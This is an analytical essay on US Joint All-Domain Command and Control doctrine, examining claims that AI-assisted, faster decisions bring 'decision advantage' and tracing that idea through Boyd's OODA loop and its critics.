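# Decision advantage, machine-speed command and human judgment in JADC2 doctrine

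## What JADC2 is and what it promises commanders

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the United States military's effort to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all its services. If it succeeds, a Navy radar will be able to send a target to an Army missile battery, and the officer responsible for both will see the data from each. The Department of Defense set out the goals in 2019 and in 2023 renamed the effort Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), adding "Combined" to refer to allies. The department stresses that CJADC2 is a concept to guide many separate purchases and upgrades, not a single system. Its central claim is that commanders who can draw on data from everywhere, with artificial intelligence (AI) to help sort it, will win by deciding faster than an adversary can.

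### Commanders, domains and the kill chain

Command and control (C2) covers a commander's authority to direct forces and the people, procedures and systems that carry the orders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes the formal core of C2 in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) as a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. C2 activities include choosing targets and what to use against each of them, as well as deciding where to send a brigade.

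The domains are the settings where forces operate: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The services have tended to build C2 systems for their own domains, which is a large part of why the systems connect so badly. JADC2 is intended mainly for joint force commanders, officers with authority over forces from more than one service. The post may be permanent, such as head of one of the 11 combatant commands that run US operations (Central Command, for example, covers the Middle East), or temporary, such as head of a task force for a single crisis.

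GAO found that data arrived in large operations centres from several systems, on several displays. Analysts read one screen and typed what they found into another system, because the data came in different formats or at different levels of classification. The military's nickname for this is "swivel chair" analysis. Officials at Central Command gave GAO an example. To find out whether a course of action (one candidate plan for a military task) was feasible, planners used to collect information from the operations and logistics staffs and combine it in documents and slide decks. After the Pentagon's digital and AI office joined two large data systems, a planner could see a supply problem on the screen at once and adjust the plan. This example is about as favourable to JADC2 as one could choose, because the time saved had been spent on copying and the planner lost no time for thought.

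Much of the interest in speed, however, concerns the kill chain, which is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. US doctrine commonly lists six. Take a mobile missile launcher:

- **Find:** a sensor picks up something that may be a launcher.
- **Fix:** analysts establish what it is and exactly where it is.
- **Track:** sensors follow it if it moves.
- **Target:** the staff choose a weapon, check the strike against the law and the rules of engagement, and obtain approval.
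- **Engage:** a unit receives the order and fires.
- **Assess:** analysts look at what the strike did, and the commander decides whether to repeat it.

The most important human judgment comes in the targeting step, but it depends on every step before it. If analysts mistake a lorry for a launcher when they fix the target, the force can carry out every later step correctly and still destroy the wrong target.

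Software can now help at each of these steps. A decision-support system fuses data, ranks options or recommends actions, and a person accepts or rejects what it offers. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. US commands do much of their decision-support work in the Maven Smart System, a platform that the government owns and Palantir developed. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), users can identify targets, weigh responses and follow the results in one interface, and the Joint Staff and combatant commands use it to support CJADC2. In September 2026, a Pentagon official put the number of users above 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel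 use Maven Smart System*).

Three phrases describe a person's role in a machine's actions. With a human in the loop, a person must start or approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine starts the action while a person monitors it and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. These phrases don't indicate how carefully a person reviews an action. An officer who approves each recommended strike is in the loop whether the review takes two seconds or an hour. The phrases also need to be tied to a specific action, because a person may approve every strike even though software alone chose which of ten thousand images an analyst would see.

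### New names and a first version

The longer name, CJADC2, came into general use in 2023, although the Army and Air Force had already used it in a 2020 agreement. Pentagon officials wanted to signal that US forces fight alongside allies "all the time", as one official said at a Washington conference (Demarest, 2023, *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*). In February 2024 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced a "minimum viable capability", a term adapted from software, where it means the first version of a product that is good enough to use. It combined software applications, data integration and cross-domain operational concepts, according to Clark (2024) in *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability*. The capability grew out of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of tests that the Pentagon's digital and AI office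 ran every few months (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). Hicks called it fast and extremely reliable but declined, for security reasons, to say where it was or what it was for, so outsiders have only her word for its performance. In September 2025 President Trump authorised "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense, through the executive order *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), in the Federal Register, but the statutory name remains in force until Congress changes the law. The House passed a defence bill with the new name in July 2026, by 216 to 212, as Freking (2026) reported in *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*, but Congress had still not finished work on the bill in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security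 Outlook* (2026).

### The 2022 strategy: sense, make sense, act

The department set out its goals for JADC2 in an eight-page public document, the *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022). It was released that March, almost a year after Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed the strategy itself. Breaking Defense, in *Pentagon’s JADC2 strategy* (2022), called it "a bit of a damp squib", with ambitious goals and little about how to reach them. That is a fair complaint from a reporter interested in progress, but the goals and their exact wording are what matter for the question of speed and judgment.

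The department divides command and control into three functions. To *sense* is to collect, combine and share data from every domain and from friendly, hostile and neutral sources. To *make sense* is to analyse the data to understand what is happening and predict what the adversary will do. To *act* is to make decisions and pass them on to the force. Decision-making therefore shares a function with sending orders, and it comes after analysis, much of which the department wants to hand to machines.

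Under "make sense", the Department of Defense writes that AI and machine learning will "help accelerate the commander's decision cycle", the repeated sequence of observing a situation, acting on it and observing again. Machines will automatically exchange data drawn directly from sensors and process it in bulk, which would greatly reduce the need for staff to switch between separate systems. The department also wants help predicting the adversary's intentions, but the case for using machines is weaker there. Sensors record positions, movements and signals, and a person has to infer intentions from these or software has to guess at them. A commander who receives the software's guess as part of the picture may not notice that it is a guess.

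The department describes the speed it wants in relative terms. A commander's cycle should run "faster relative to adversary abilities", and the force should be able to "act inside an adversary's decision cycle". This roughly means finishing a move before the adversary has finished responding to the previous one, so that the response fits a situation that has already passed. The summary gives no figure in minutes or hours and doesn't list the decisions that most need to go faster. The goal applies to all levels and phases of war, from shooting down an incoming missile, for which a commander has seconds, to opening a second front, for which a commander might reasonably want weeks. The summary also extends JADC2 to nuclear command and control "where appropriate", without explaining when that would be. It doesn't suggest that AI should take part in nuclear decisions.

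JADC2 is meant to give commanders "information and decision advantage", a phrase the department uses throughout the summary but never defines. A force can easily have better information and still be unable to make and carry out sound decisions before the adversary responds.

### Bundled authorities and mission command

Faster analysis does not help much if a commander then waits hours for permission to act. The department recognized this problem and wrote in the summary that new AI tools will create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities" at every level from the strategic down to the front line.

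The department gives no example of such a bundle. Suppose a commander wants to jam a radar, disrupt its network with a cyber attack and then bomb it. Each action may need permission from a different superior. A bundle would combine the three permissions. The superiors would sign them before the fighting began, and they would take effect on a stated event, such as the radar locking on to an American aircraft. The commander would not have to wait for permission at that point because the superiors would have decided beforehand.

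But their decision is a rule for a type of case. Nobody with the original authority looks at the particular radar on the day, when it may stand beside a hospital or the two governments may have agreed a ceasefire an hour earlier. How much this matters depends on what happens when the event occurs. If the bundle passes to a subordinate officer, that officer can still notice the hospital and hold back, and the arrangement is ordinary delegation, which armies have always practised. If software detects the event and starts the response, the last human judgment about the strike may be weeks old. The department's term "event-driven" fits either arrangement, because it does not specify who or what confirms that the event has taken place.

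The department also relies on mission command, which is much less ambiguous. Under mission command, leaders state their intent and subordinates decide how to fulfil it. In the summary, it applies when communications have failed or when events move too quickly for a subordinate to ask for guidance. The department expects communications to fail often. It wants forces that can operate with minimum guidance, and staffs that train with their sensors and links badly degraded or lost and the adversary's intentions unclear.

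So the department has two routes to speed in mind. In the first, software gives a commander a fuller picture sooner. In the second, a subordinate who understands the commander's purpose acts without waiting for him. The second route is older, needs no network, and gets its speed from human judgment. The two can work together, but they can also conflict. A general who can see every vehicle on a screen will be tempted to direct them all, and subordinates who are used to direction from above get little practice in acting without it. The department asks for both approaches but does not discuss how a force might lose one while acquiring the other.

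### Speed and judgment without an exchange rate

The department clearly wants people to keep making decisions. Under "act", it describes combining "the human elements of decision-making" with technical means, and one of its five lines of effort concerns the "human enterprise", which includes educating leaders. In the conclusion it claims to have addressed "the unique aspects of human decision-making", but the summary never identifies those aspects or uses the word "loop". Hicks made a similar promise in 2024 when, according to Clark, she said that investments in AI could improve the speed, quality and accuracy of commanders' decisions.

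Sometimes all of these do improve together, as they did for the planners at Central Command. The difficulty begins once software has taken over the copying and collecting, and only the thinking is left to shorten. For example, a launcher may be due to drive off in five minutes when an intelligence officer wants ten to find out who is in the house next to it. The department wants decisions to be both fast and human, but the summary does not help a commander who must trade some of one for more of the other. It sets no minimum time for review and does not name any kind of decision for which a slower cycle would be acceptable. The commander cannot even count on keeping the minutes that the software saves, because speed is judged relative to the adversary, and a faster adversary would require faster decisions.

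Silence in an eight-page summary may mean little. The full strategy contains classified material and may include more, and other documents set the limits on the use of force, above all the directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the public record since 2022 has not filled the gap. In October 2024 the team that coordinates CJADC2 completed a list of 12 functions that its systems should perform, which GAO reproduces in outline. The functions include managing authorities such as rules of engagement, and sending subordinates the broad orders that mission command requires. Another is to generate courses of action and "select optimal courses". A plan is optimal only by some measure, and somebody has to choose that measure before software can rank the plans. The plan that finishes soonest is unlikely to be the one that puts the fewest civilians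 at risk. GAO's outline does not specify who chooses the measure, or whether a commander must confirm what the system selects.

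## What decision advantage means and how the argument for speed runs

Pentagon leaders promised commanders decision advantage for some years before any of them defined it. Brian Price's *Decision Advantage and Initiative* (2024) collects the definitions that eventually appeared, and they don't agree. In November 2021 the Air Force described decision advantage, without mentioning speed, as the product of understanding the situation, sharing information, and making and communicating decisions while keeping an advantage in every domain. Seven months later the Joint Staff, in its main publication on campaigns, wrote of leaders making decisions "at the speed required to outpace adversaries". The Army instead used the term "decision dominance", which General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, explained in 2021 as a commander's ability to "sense, understand, decide, act and assess faster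 and more effectively than any adversary".

The idea of decision advantage predates JADC2. *Joint Vision 2020*, a 2000 statement of what American forces should become over the next two decades, distinguished information superiority from decision superiority. Information superiority was the capability to collect, process and pass on a steady flow of information while exploiting or denying the enemy's ability to do the same. Decision superiority was "better decisions arrived at and implemented faster than an opponent can react". The document warned that decision superiority required the right organisation, doctrine, training and experience as well as superior information.

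Their definition is still the most useful official one, because it covers the quality of a decision, its execution and the deadline. Later writers have not always kept all three. *Making Joint All Domain Command and Control a Reality* (2022), by David Deptula, a retired Air Force general and a leading advocate of JADC2, omits the word "better" and defines decision superiority as the ability to assimilate, analyse and act on information "more rapidly than an adversary".

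The Army was also promoting the term "information advantage" in May 2021, before its doctrine defined it, according to Army Times' *US Army emphasizes information advantage* (2021). The Army's later definition, reproduced in The Lightning Press' *Relative Advantages*, is a condition in which a force holds the initiative in understanding, decision-making and the behaviour of the people who matter to the operation. Because this definition already includes better decisions, it can't be used to test whether better information leads to them. A clearer definition would be having better or earlier information than the enemy, regardless of how the force uses it.

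Decision speed also differs from tempo. Decision speed is how long one decision takes. Tempo is the rate at which a force acts relative to its enemy, and it depends on fuel, ammunition and transport as well as on headquarters. A general who decides in a minute and then waits a day for lorries has high decision speed but low tempo. A force can also improve its relative tempo without acting faster, by slowing the enemy down. The Army's 2023 doctrine on information allows for this. As summarized in The Lightning Press' *ADP 3-13, Information (2023)*, small advantages, exploited quickly and in combination, slow the enemy's decisions and let Army forces dictate the tempo. A commander who has confused the enemy may therefore have more time to exercise judgment.

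### Fast, faster or better

These definitions rest on three different ideas of what the advantage is: deciding fast, deciding faster than the enemy, and deciding better within the time available. Officials often move between them in a single sentence. In July 2026, Military Times summarised Pentagon leaders' aim as deciding "quicker and more accurately than an adversary".

Suppose a general sees an armoured column approaching a northern bridge and sends his reserve there within ten minutes. The tanks are inflatable, and the real attack comes in the south an hour later. The general decided much faster than the enemy staff, who spent days on their plan, but he had no advantage. His speed helped the enemy, since a slower general might have waited for a second report and still had his reserve when the real attack came.

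A force that decides more slowly can still have the advantage if it chooses when and where to fight. For example, guerrillas might spend three weeks planning an ambush on a patrol whose army can order an air strike in five minutes. The guerrillas choose the road and the day, and they leave before the aircraft arrive.

A defender of speed can reply that planning time should not count. The patrol could not respond until the shooting started, and the guerrillas had finished before the response came, so they acted faster than their opponent could react, as *Joint Vision 2020* requires. This reply is correct, but it does not support a general argument for shorter decisions. If time counts only from the moment the enemy can notice a move, the guerrillas' three weeks of careful thought beforehand did not put them at a disadvantage.

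Defining decision advantage as deciding better within the time available gives the right answer in both cases, and it still makes speed essential when the deadline is short. A ship's captain who needs fifty seconds to respond to a missile forty seconds away will respond too late, however careful the decision. The definition also fits Deptula's own example, the Battle of Britain. The Luftwaffe chose when and where to attack, and the Royal Air Force needed to send up the right squadrons before the bombers arrived. It didn't need to plan faster than the German staff. The definition's practical weakness is that people find it much harder to agree on the quality of a decision than on its speed.

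### Price's answer: initiative

Price argues that advantage comes from the action that follows a decision, not from the decision itself. He therefore defines decision advantage as having and recognising the right information at the right time, making timely decisions from it, acting on them, and so seizing or keeping the initiative.

Military planners had disagreed over whether decision advantage was a condition or a process. Some saw it as a state of superior understanding, helped by technology. Others thought that state meaningless without a method for turning understanding into plans and orders. Price thinks a definition needs both. His example of the process is the decision-support matrix, which students learn to draw up at the Air Command and Staff College, where he teaches. Before an operation, the staff list the decisions the commander will probably face, the information that should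 settle each one, and the risks. They have therefore done much of the thinking by the time the information arrives. Price reports that this speeds up decisions even when the staff do it by hand, and he expects JADC2 to automate much of the work of collecting and displaying the information.

Price uses "initiative" to mean the driving force that comes from timely decision and action. It leaves one side free to manoeuvre and narrows the other side's options. A chess player forced into a move she would rather not make has lost it. At most one side can hold the initiative at a time, and a commander can believe he has it when he doesn't. Price also distinguishes initiative from attacking, because a defender can drive the action by inviting the enemy into a move. The guerrillas in the example and the staff with the inflatable tanks both had the initiative.

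His definition handles these cases well, but it makes the argument for JADC2 harder to test. If seizing the initiative is part of the definition, nobody can tell whether a commander has decision advantage until the enemy has reacted. The claim that decision advantage brings the initiative also becomes true by definition, so it can't justify buying a network. To test the argument, it is better to define decision advantage as being able to make and carry out sound decisions before the adversary can respond, and to ask separately whether this brings the initiative.

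### The argument in six premises

Advocates rarely set out the whole case in order. It can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Networked sensors, with AI to fuse their data, give a commander a truer picture sooner.
2. AI support shortens the commander's decisions without making them worse.
3. Shorter decisions bring earlier effects on the enemy.
4. A force that acts before the enemy can adjust gains the initiative.
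5. A force that keeps the initiative wins campaigns.
6. People keep their judgment throughout.

Premises 1 to 5 form a chain from sensors to victory. Premise 6 is a condition on how the force wins, and it conflicts with premise 2 if AI saves time by cutting the time the commander spends thinking.

The case for speed is most persuasive when it starts from the military balance with China. A joint statement by writers from three service backgrounds, published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that China has spent years preparing to counter the traditional American way of fighting, and that new American weapons will not arrive in time to change the balance before 2030. Even if the United States could build a much larger force, it would struggle to deploy and supply it. But it can combine its existing forces in more ways and at a higher tempo. Chinese planners would then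 be less certain of what they would face, which should help deter an attack. The statement is also critical of the programme as it stood, and expresses doubt that the Pentagon's top-down approach would produce results within the decade.

Christian Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, gives an account of how speed wins. According to American University's *Book Review*, his book *The Kill Chain* (2020) reduces the kill chain to understanding what is happening, deciding what to do, and acting to achieve the objective. In a Hudson interview with Bryan Clark (*Transcript*, 2020), Brose said that unmanned aircraft still need many people behind each machine, and that he wants one person to command many machines. Such a force could act so often, and in so many places, that it "fractures" the enemy's ability to decide. In a later discussion reported by the research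 organisation CNA (2021), he argued that this helps deter war, because an opponent who expects to lose the capacity to sense, decide and act has less reason to start one. By 2020 Brose was chief strategy officer of Anduril, which builds such systems for the military. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't refute his argument.

Bryan Clark added that players in war games liked having cheap unmanned systems to overwhelm the enemy's defences, but valued them most as a distraction while a few better platforms struck command posts and long-range sensors. He called this "taking away his eyes while simultaneously keeping his hands busy". The advantage in these games came largely from degrading the enemy's decisions.

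The best defence of human judgment comes from General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led the commands responsible for defending North America. His *Decision Superiority Through Joint All-Domain Command and Control* compares a commander to a quarterback. A veteran recognises the opposing defence from twenty years of games, and software that has analysed those games could give a rookie some of the same knowledge. Machines might likewise detect the early signs of an attack before anything has left the ground, giving commanders "more time to prepare a response". On this account, faster sensing adds to the time for deliberation rather than reducing it, and O'Shaughnessy writes that "humans will still make the decision". Serving officers still take this position. Major General John Cogbill of the 11th Airborne Division told a conference in May 2026 that AI "cannot replace the command responsibility",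 according to EIN Presswire's *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority* (2026).

For premise 5, advocates mostly appeal to history. Deptula claims that victory has repeatedly gone to the side with the decision advantage. Ryan (2022), in *The Indispensable Domain*, says success in war comes partly from better knowledge, better decisions, more effective direction of forces and faster kill chains. Clark, Crone and Patt, in *The Quick and the Dead*, make a related but different claim, that a force that adapts faster over repeated engagements can defeat one with superior firepower. Learning from past battles takes longer than approving a strike, and a force might be good at one and poor at the other.

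### Premise 1: whether the picture is truer

Hardly anyone disputes that good sensors help. In *Big Centralization, Small Bets, and the Warfighting Implications of Middling Progress*, Sharp and Hacker (2023) doubt much about JADC2 but count superior information among the "timeless" advantages in war. Price admires the strategist John Boyd but criticises him for dismissing the sensor networks of his day, and points out that few Americans would now willingly go to war without radar aircraft such as AWACS.

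O'Shaughnessy gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when his command directed the military's response inside the United States. At first, staff passed reports up the hierarchy and combined them in spreadsheets and slides, which took hundreds of hours and produced reports "too stale to be useful". The command then gave medical units smart devices to enter data directly and combined it with other sources. On 14 April 2020 a model predicted an outbreak around Stamford, Connecticut, and O'Shaughnessy sent medical teams. He reports 412 new cases on 19 April and 2,109 by 22 April. This is good evidence that a network can provide a more useful picture sooner, but it is a single success chosen by the commander responsible, and he gives no count of failed predictions. The larger limitation is that the system faced no adversary trying to jam the devices or fool the model.

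The JADC2 network depends on radio links, satellites and data centres, all of which an enemy can attack. Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat* (2025) notes that links that work perfectly in training may fail when someone jams the frequencies or cuts the cables. In Ukraine, according to Military Times, Russian electronic warfare has cut off units and left junior leaders to make serious decisions with incomplete information. Deptula thinks large command centres and radar aircraft will not survive a war with a peer, and that the United States will have exchanged one vulnerable system for another unless it can defend the satellites that replace them.

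Unlike jamming, a successful deception leaves no visible gap in the battlefield picture. Price describes reflexive control, the Russian practice of feeding an opponent ambiguous information and steering him towards decisions that suit Russia. Fusing sensor data may make this problem worse. If three sensors report the same inflatable tank, software that treats agreement as confirmation will become more confident that the tank is real. Predictive software can also be deceived. O'Shaughnessy suggests that orders for spare parts, or commodity prices near a base, might reveal that an army is about to move. An enemy who learns which signs the software uses can fake them, for example by ordering spare parts when it has no plans to move its army.

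Stale data is the problem JADC2 is best placed to solve, as the pandemic example showed. But faster collection alone does not solve it, because conditions keep changing while people deliberate. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that a staff observes its environment early in the decision cycle and may then act on an outdated assessment. They would have machines observe continuously while a person supervises and makes the final decision. They write about contests over what people believe and offer no experiment, but the point also applies to targets, because the commander needs a picture that is still true when the order takes effect.

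More sensors also produce more data than people can absorb. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its 2022 summary that the growing volume "threatens to overwhelm" even the technical means of collecting it. Deptula proposes giving each user only the relevant part. He cites Cold War fighter pilots, who had to follow several radio conversations, a radar and missile alarms while flying the aircraft, until newer fighters combined the information for them. The precedent is fair, but a pilot's needs are much easier to specify in advance than a theatre commander's. Somebody has to decide what the software leaves out, and the commander cannot question a report that never reached the screen. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel, whose division is testing the Army's new command system, prefers the opposite approach. He praised the system for giving the commander "the rawest, most up-to-date data", according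 to Osborn (2026), in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*. Raw data avoids the problem of filtering, but it reaches the commander before anyone has checked it.

Advocates reply that they never assumed perfect conditions. The department wants to remove single points of failure and add alternative communications. Contractors offer backup satellites that take over automatically, and "zero-trust" security, which treats every connection as possibly compromised. If the network fails anyway, subordinates fall back on mission command. Bryan Clark expects this to favour the United States, because American officers have more practice improvising than those of a top-down adversary. Brose agreed, but thought the military would first have to "relearn a lot" about mission command.

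The reply works best against jamming, where alternative routes do keep some data moving. It does little about deception. Zero-trust checks can establish that a message came from a particular radar, but a genuine radar can still report a decoy as a real target. Mission command lets the force keep operating, but it doesn't support the premise that the network will provide a truer picture. A captain who loses his link and acts sensibly on his general's intent has succeeded through training and judgment, without that picture.

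Premise 1 therefore holds only if enough links survive and the enemy has not fooled the sensors. Commanders can usually check the links during a battle, but they may learn only afterwards that the sensors were fooled. Sharp and Hacker think that fully integrated command and control is probably as unattainable now as it was in the 1960s, and they ask the Pentagon to make sure that a half-finished JADC2 does not leave American forces worse off than before. That could happen if junior officers had lost the habit of mission command by the time an enemy jammed the network.

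## Boyd's OODA loop and what it says about speed

Much of the official language about speed comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot who later worked on aircraft design and then the theory of war. When the Department of Defense wrote in 2022 of acting "inside an adversary's decision cycle", its wording was very close to his, and Price finds Boyd's model at the core of the JADC2 concept documents. Boyd's OODA loop divides the work of command into observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting, after which the commander observes again. Boyd thought orientation mattered most, and a fast commander can still orient badly. In the popular version of his model, the side that goes round the loop faster wins, and Boyd sometimes talked that way himself.

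### From fighter aircraft to headquarters

The usual story of the loop begins in the Korean War, where American pilots in the F-86 did much better than their opponents in the Soviet-built MiG-15, although the MiG could climb faster and fly higher. Boyd, who had flown in that war, later developed a mathematical model of how quickly an aircraft can gain and lose energy as it manoeuvres. According to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), a collection of his slides and lecture transcripts with commentary, Boyd attributed the American successes to a combination of good training, a clear view from the cockpit that let pilots see the enemy early, and an aircraft that was better at "fast transients", or rapid changes in the way it was pointing or banking.

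This is weak evidence for a theory of fast decisions. The view helped the American pilot observe, his training helped him interpret what he saw, and his aircraft's agility helped him act. None of these advantages is a measure of how long he took to decide, and he could have won with them while deciding no faster than his opponent. They also all favoured the same side, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

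Boyd denied that the loop came from Korea. When Roger Spiller, a professor at an Army institute, criticised his work in the early 1980s, Boyd wrote in the margin that the loop came from "work and anomalies" in the development and flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17, two prototype fighters of the 1970s. Brown and Osinga, who reproduce the note, say Boyd had noticed differences in how people performed and perceived during the tests. He concluded that a fighter needed to lose energy quickly as well as gain it, while turning more tightly than its opponent. A pilot who slows abruptly in a hard turn can make an attacker overshoot and become the target. So even in the air, where speed seems most obviously useful, Boyd wanted pilots to be able to slow down as suddenly as they sped up.

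He then looked for the same pattern in military history. His longest briefing, "Patterns of Conflict", covered wars and theorists from Sun Tzu onwards. He drafted it in 1977 and revised it for about a decade. A complete delivery took around eight hours, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* on Slightly East of New, a website run by his collaborator Chet Richards. In *Organic Design for Command and Control* (1987), Boyd applied the idea to headquarters and wrote that one could think of the OODA loop as the command-and-control loop. He first published a diagram of the loop in June 1995, in "The Essence of Winning and Losing", a set of five slides. According to Slightly East of New, he went through a great many versions before he settled on that one. Brown and Osinga point out that Boyd never drew the circle of four boxes common in military briefings.

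### The diagram, step by step

In Boyd's diagram of the OODA loop, orientation takes up far more space than the other three steps, and several arrows skip steps. The four-box circle has the same four headings, but its arrows only lead from each step to the next, so readers naturally suppose that people go round it at some measurable speed and that a faster lap is better.

Suppose an air-defence officer on a warship sees an unidentified aircraft on the radar, flying towards the ship.

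During **observation**, the officer takes in outside information (the radar track), the wider situation (such as recent attacks in the area), and the effects of anything the ship has already done.

Boyd divided orientation into previous experience, cultural traditions, genetic heritage, new information, and a process he called analysis and synthesis. For this officer, experience may consist of drills in which nearly every approaching aircraft was an attacker. The service's culture may favour captains who shoot first. An airline timetable would be new information. Brown and Osinga treat genetic heritage as the physical condition a person starts with and can improve or damage, so an officer who has not slept orients worse. Analysis and synthesis means taking these pieces apart and putting them together in an explanation that fits. The officer might notice that the aircraft is climbing steadily,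 which fits an airliner after take-off better than the attackers in the drills.

**Decision.** Boyd treated a decision as a hypothesis. The officer's hypothesis might be that this is an airliner whose crew missed the first warning.

**Action.** The action tests the hypothesis. The officer calls again on the civilian distress frequency and watches whether the aircraft answers or turns.

The result of the action feeds back into observation. If it contradicts what the officer expected, it should also change the officer's orientation and therefore the next decision.

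Two arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" start from orientation. One runs back to observation, because people's expectations affect what they look for. An officer who expects an attack will watch the aircraft's speed and range and may never check the timetable. The other runs forward to action without passing through decision. It represents trained responses, like those of a sports team or family whose members know each other too well to need instructions. Much of the quickness Boyd admired comes from these responses, which save skilled people time by removing the need for a deliberate decision rather than by hurrying a necessary one.

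Both arrows can also make a mistake worse. If the officer starts with the wrong picture and goes round the loop five times in a minute, each round may bring in more evidence selected to fit that picture. Boyd illustrated how orientation affects perception with a party game in which twenty people pass a message round a circle. The message comes back changed even though everyone tries to repeat it exactly, because each person emphasises different things. A report can change in the same way as it is passed up to a general.

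### What getting inside an opponent's loop means

In "Patterns of Conflict", Boyd said the aim was to create mismatches between the events an adversary observes or imagines and those he must react to in order to survive. Getting inside an adversary's loop therefore means making his picture of the situation wrong and continuing to change the situation so that he can't correct it in time, and acting quickly is one way to do this.

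Germany's attack on France in 1940, one of Boyd's cases, shows how the parts fit together. The attack through the Netherlands and Belgium drew the best Allied armies north, where their commanders expected the main battle. The main German armoured force came through the Ardennes forest, further south. By the time the tanks reached the river Meuse, the Allies had already misjudged where the main attack would come. The tanks' speed then mattered a great deal, because French commanders kept issuing orders based on positions the Germans had left. But the Germans had worked on the plan for months, and much of its effect came from fitting what the Allies already believed.

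Boyd's other means include ambiguity, deception, and menacing an enemy in several places at once. He also recommended isolating enemy units by cutting their links to each other and to the outside world, until each acts on its own incomplete picture. His tactical advice in the same briefing was to go through the loop "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity". Irregularity may require a force to wait. Brown and Osinga explain that a force should vary its speed, because an enemy can learn the rhythm of one that always attacks as soon as it can.

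Boyd wanted different levels of command to work at different speeds. In his account of blitzkrieg, each level's decision cycle lengthens as its commander has to deal with more units and events. The faster rhythm of the lower levels works within the slower rhythm of the higher ones, which keeps the force coherent. The 2022 JADC2 summary applies its goal of a faster decision cycle to all levels and phases of war. Boyd might have accepted that an American corps headquarters should act sooner than its enemy counterpart, but his account gives no reason to push it towards the pace of a gun battery.

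Speed can also disrupt one's own side. Boyd thought that variety and rapidity magnify friction, Clausewitz's word for the difficulties that make war harder in practice than on paper, while harmony and initiative reduce it. Variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to "confusion, disorder and ultimately to chaos". Suppose a network sends targets to the artillery in thirty seconds but takes ten minutes to update the positions of friendly infantry. Making the guns faster would increase the danger of shelling the force's own soldiers. Speeding up the infantry's reports, as an advocate of JADC2 could fairly suggest, would help in this case. But in Boyd's account, harmony comes mainly from people training together and understanding the same purpose, which a faster data link can't supply.

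### A theorist of speed or of adaptation

Officers who read Boyd as a theorist of speed have plenty of evidence. In the 1987 briefing he quotes or paraphrases eight earlier commanders and theorists, and all but Clausewitz mention speed or time. Napoleon says he may lose a battle but will never lose a minute. Günther Blumentritt, a German general of the Second World War, says that each minute ahead of the enemy is an advantage.

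Brown and Osinga collect several examples of this reading. Gordon Sullivan, then the Army's chief of staff, and a co-author wrote in 1994 that armies would soon orient continuously, "decide immediately and act within an hour or less". General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, spoke explicitly of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle. Business magazines also took up the loop. Price finds General Murray's definition of decision dominance, which stresses doing everything faster than an adversary, "strikingly close" to Boyd.

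Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore who wrote the introduction to the collection, accepts that Boyd often recommended faster cycles but thinks this describes Boyd's theory only at the tactical level. He sees the larger theme as adaptation, in which a force keeps its own ability to change with circumstances while taking that ability away from the enemy. A force that reacts very quickly but is surprised every time hasn't learned anything. Osinga also stresses that Boyd wanted people to look at a problem in several ways, and to involve colleagues with different backgrounds, so that one mistaken doctrine would not govern every response.

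Price applies a similar reading to JADC2. An official graphic of the concept replaces Boyd's steps with "understand, decide, direct, employ, assess". That list includes understanding, but Price thinks descriptions of JADC2 still emphasise speed and information, and include too little about the trust, culture and education that determine how people understand what they receive. He recommends a broad education to help officers cope when an enemy feeds them ambiguous information and the software's picture no longer makes sense. He supports JADC2 and thinks it needs these human changes to work.

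Osinga and Price make the stronger case about what Boyd meant. Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the main focus of effort, and described it as the most important part of the loop because it shapes the other parts. He said nothing comparable about the decision step. But their reading makes the theory harder to test. A historian can look for counterexamples to the claim that the faster side wins. The claim that the side that adapts better wins is more plausible, but only because almost any defeat can be explained afterwards as a failure to adapt. It predicts very little unless a historian can judge how adaptable each side was before knowing who won.

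### The critics and the historical evidence

Brown and Osinga, who defend Boyd, summarise this criticism and several others. J. P. Storr, an army major writing in 2001, denied that OODA loops exist. He argued that real command processes look markedly different, with many decisions going on at once at different levels. He also thought it "tenuous" to generalise from aircraft design to the command of large formations. Osinga replies that Boyd knew about multiple loops and described them in his account of blitzkrieg. This answers the point about simultaneous decisions, but not the objection to generalising from aircraft design. A pilot observes, decides and acts alone, whereas in a division these tasks often fall to different people who may disagree, so something that speeds up a pilot may not help them.

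In a 2013 article, James Hasik objected to Boyd's borrowing from mathematics and physics, which critics have called argument by analogy and pseudoscience. The 1987 briefing gives them good reason. Boyd cites Gödel's proof, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics to show that nobody can determine the character of a system from within it. He then infers that a command system that forces its members to look inward will fall apart. Gödel's result concerns what certain formal systems of arithmetic can prove, and it implies nothing about a headquarters. Boyd's conclusion may still be right, because a staff that spends its day reconciling internal reports will probably miss what the enemy is doing, but the support for that comes from experience with staffs rather than from Gödel's proof.

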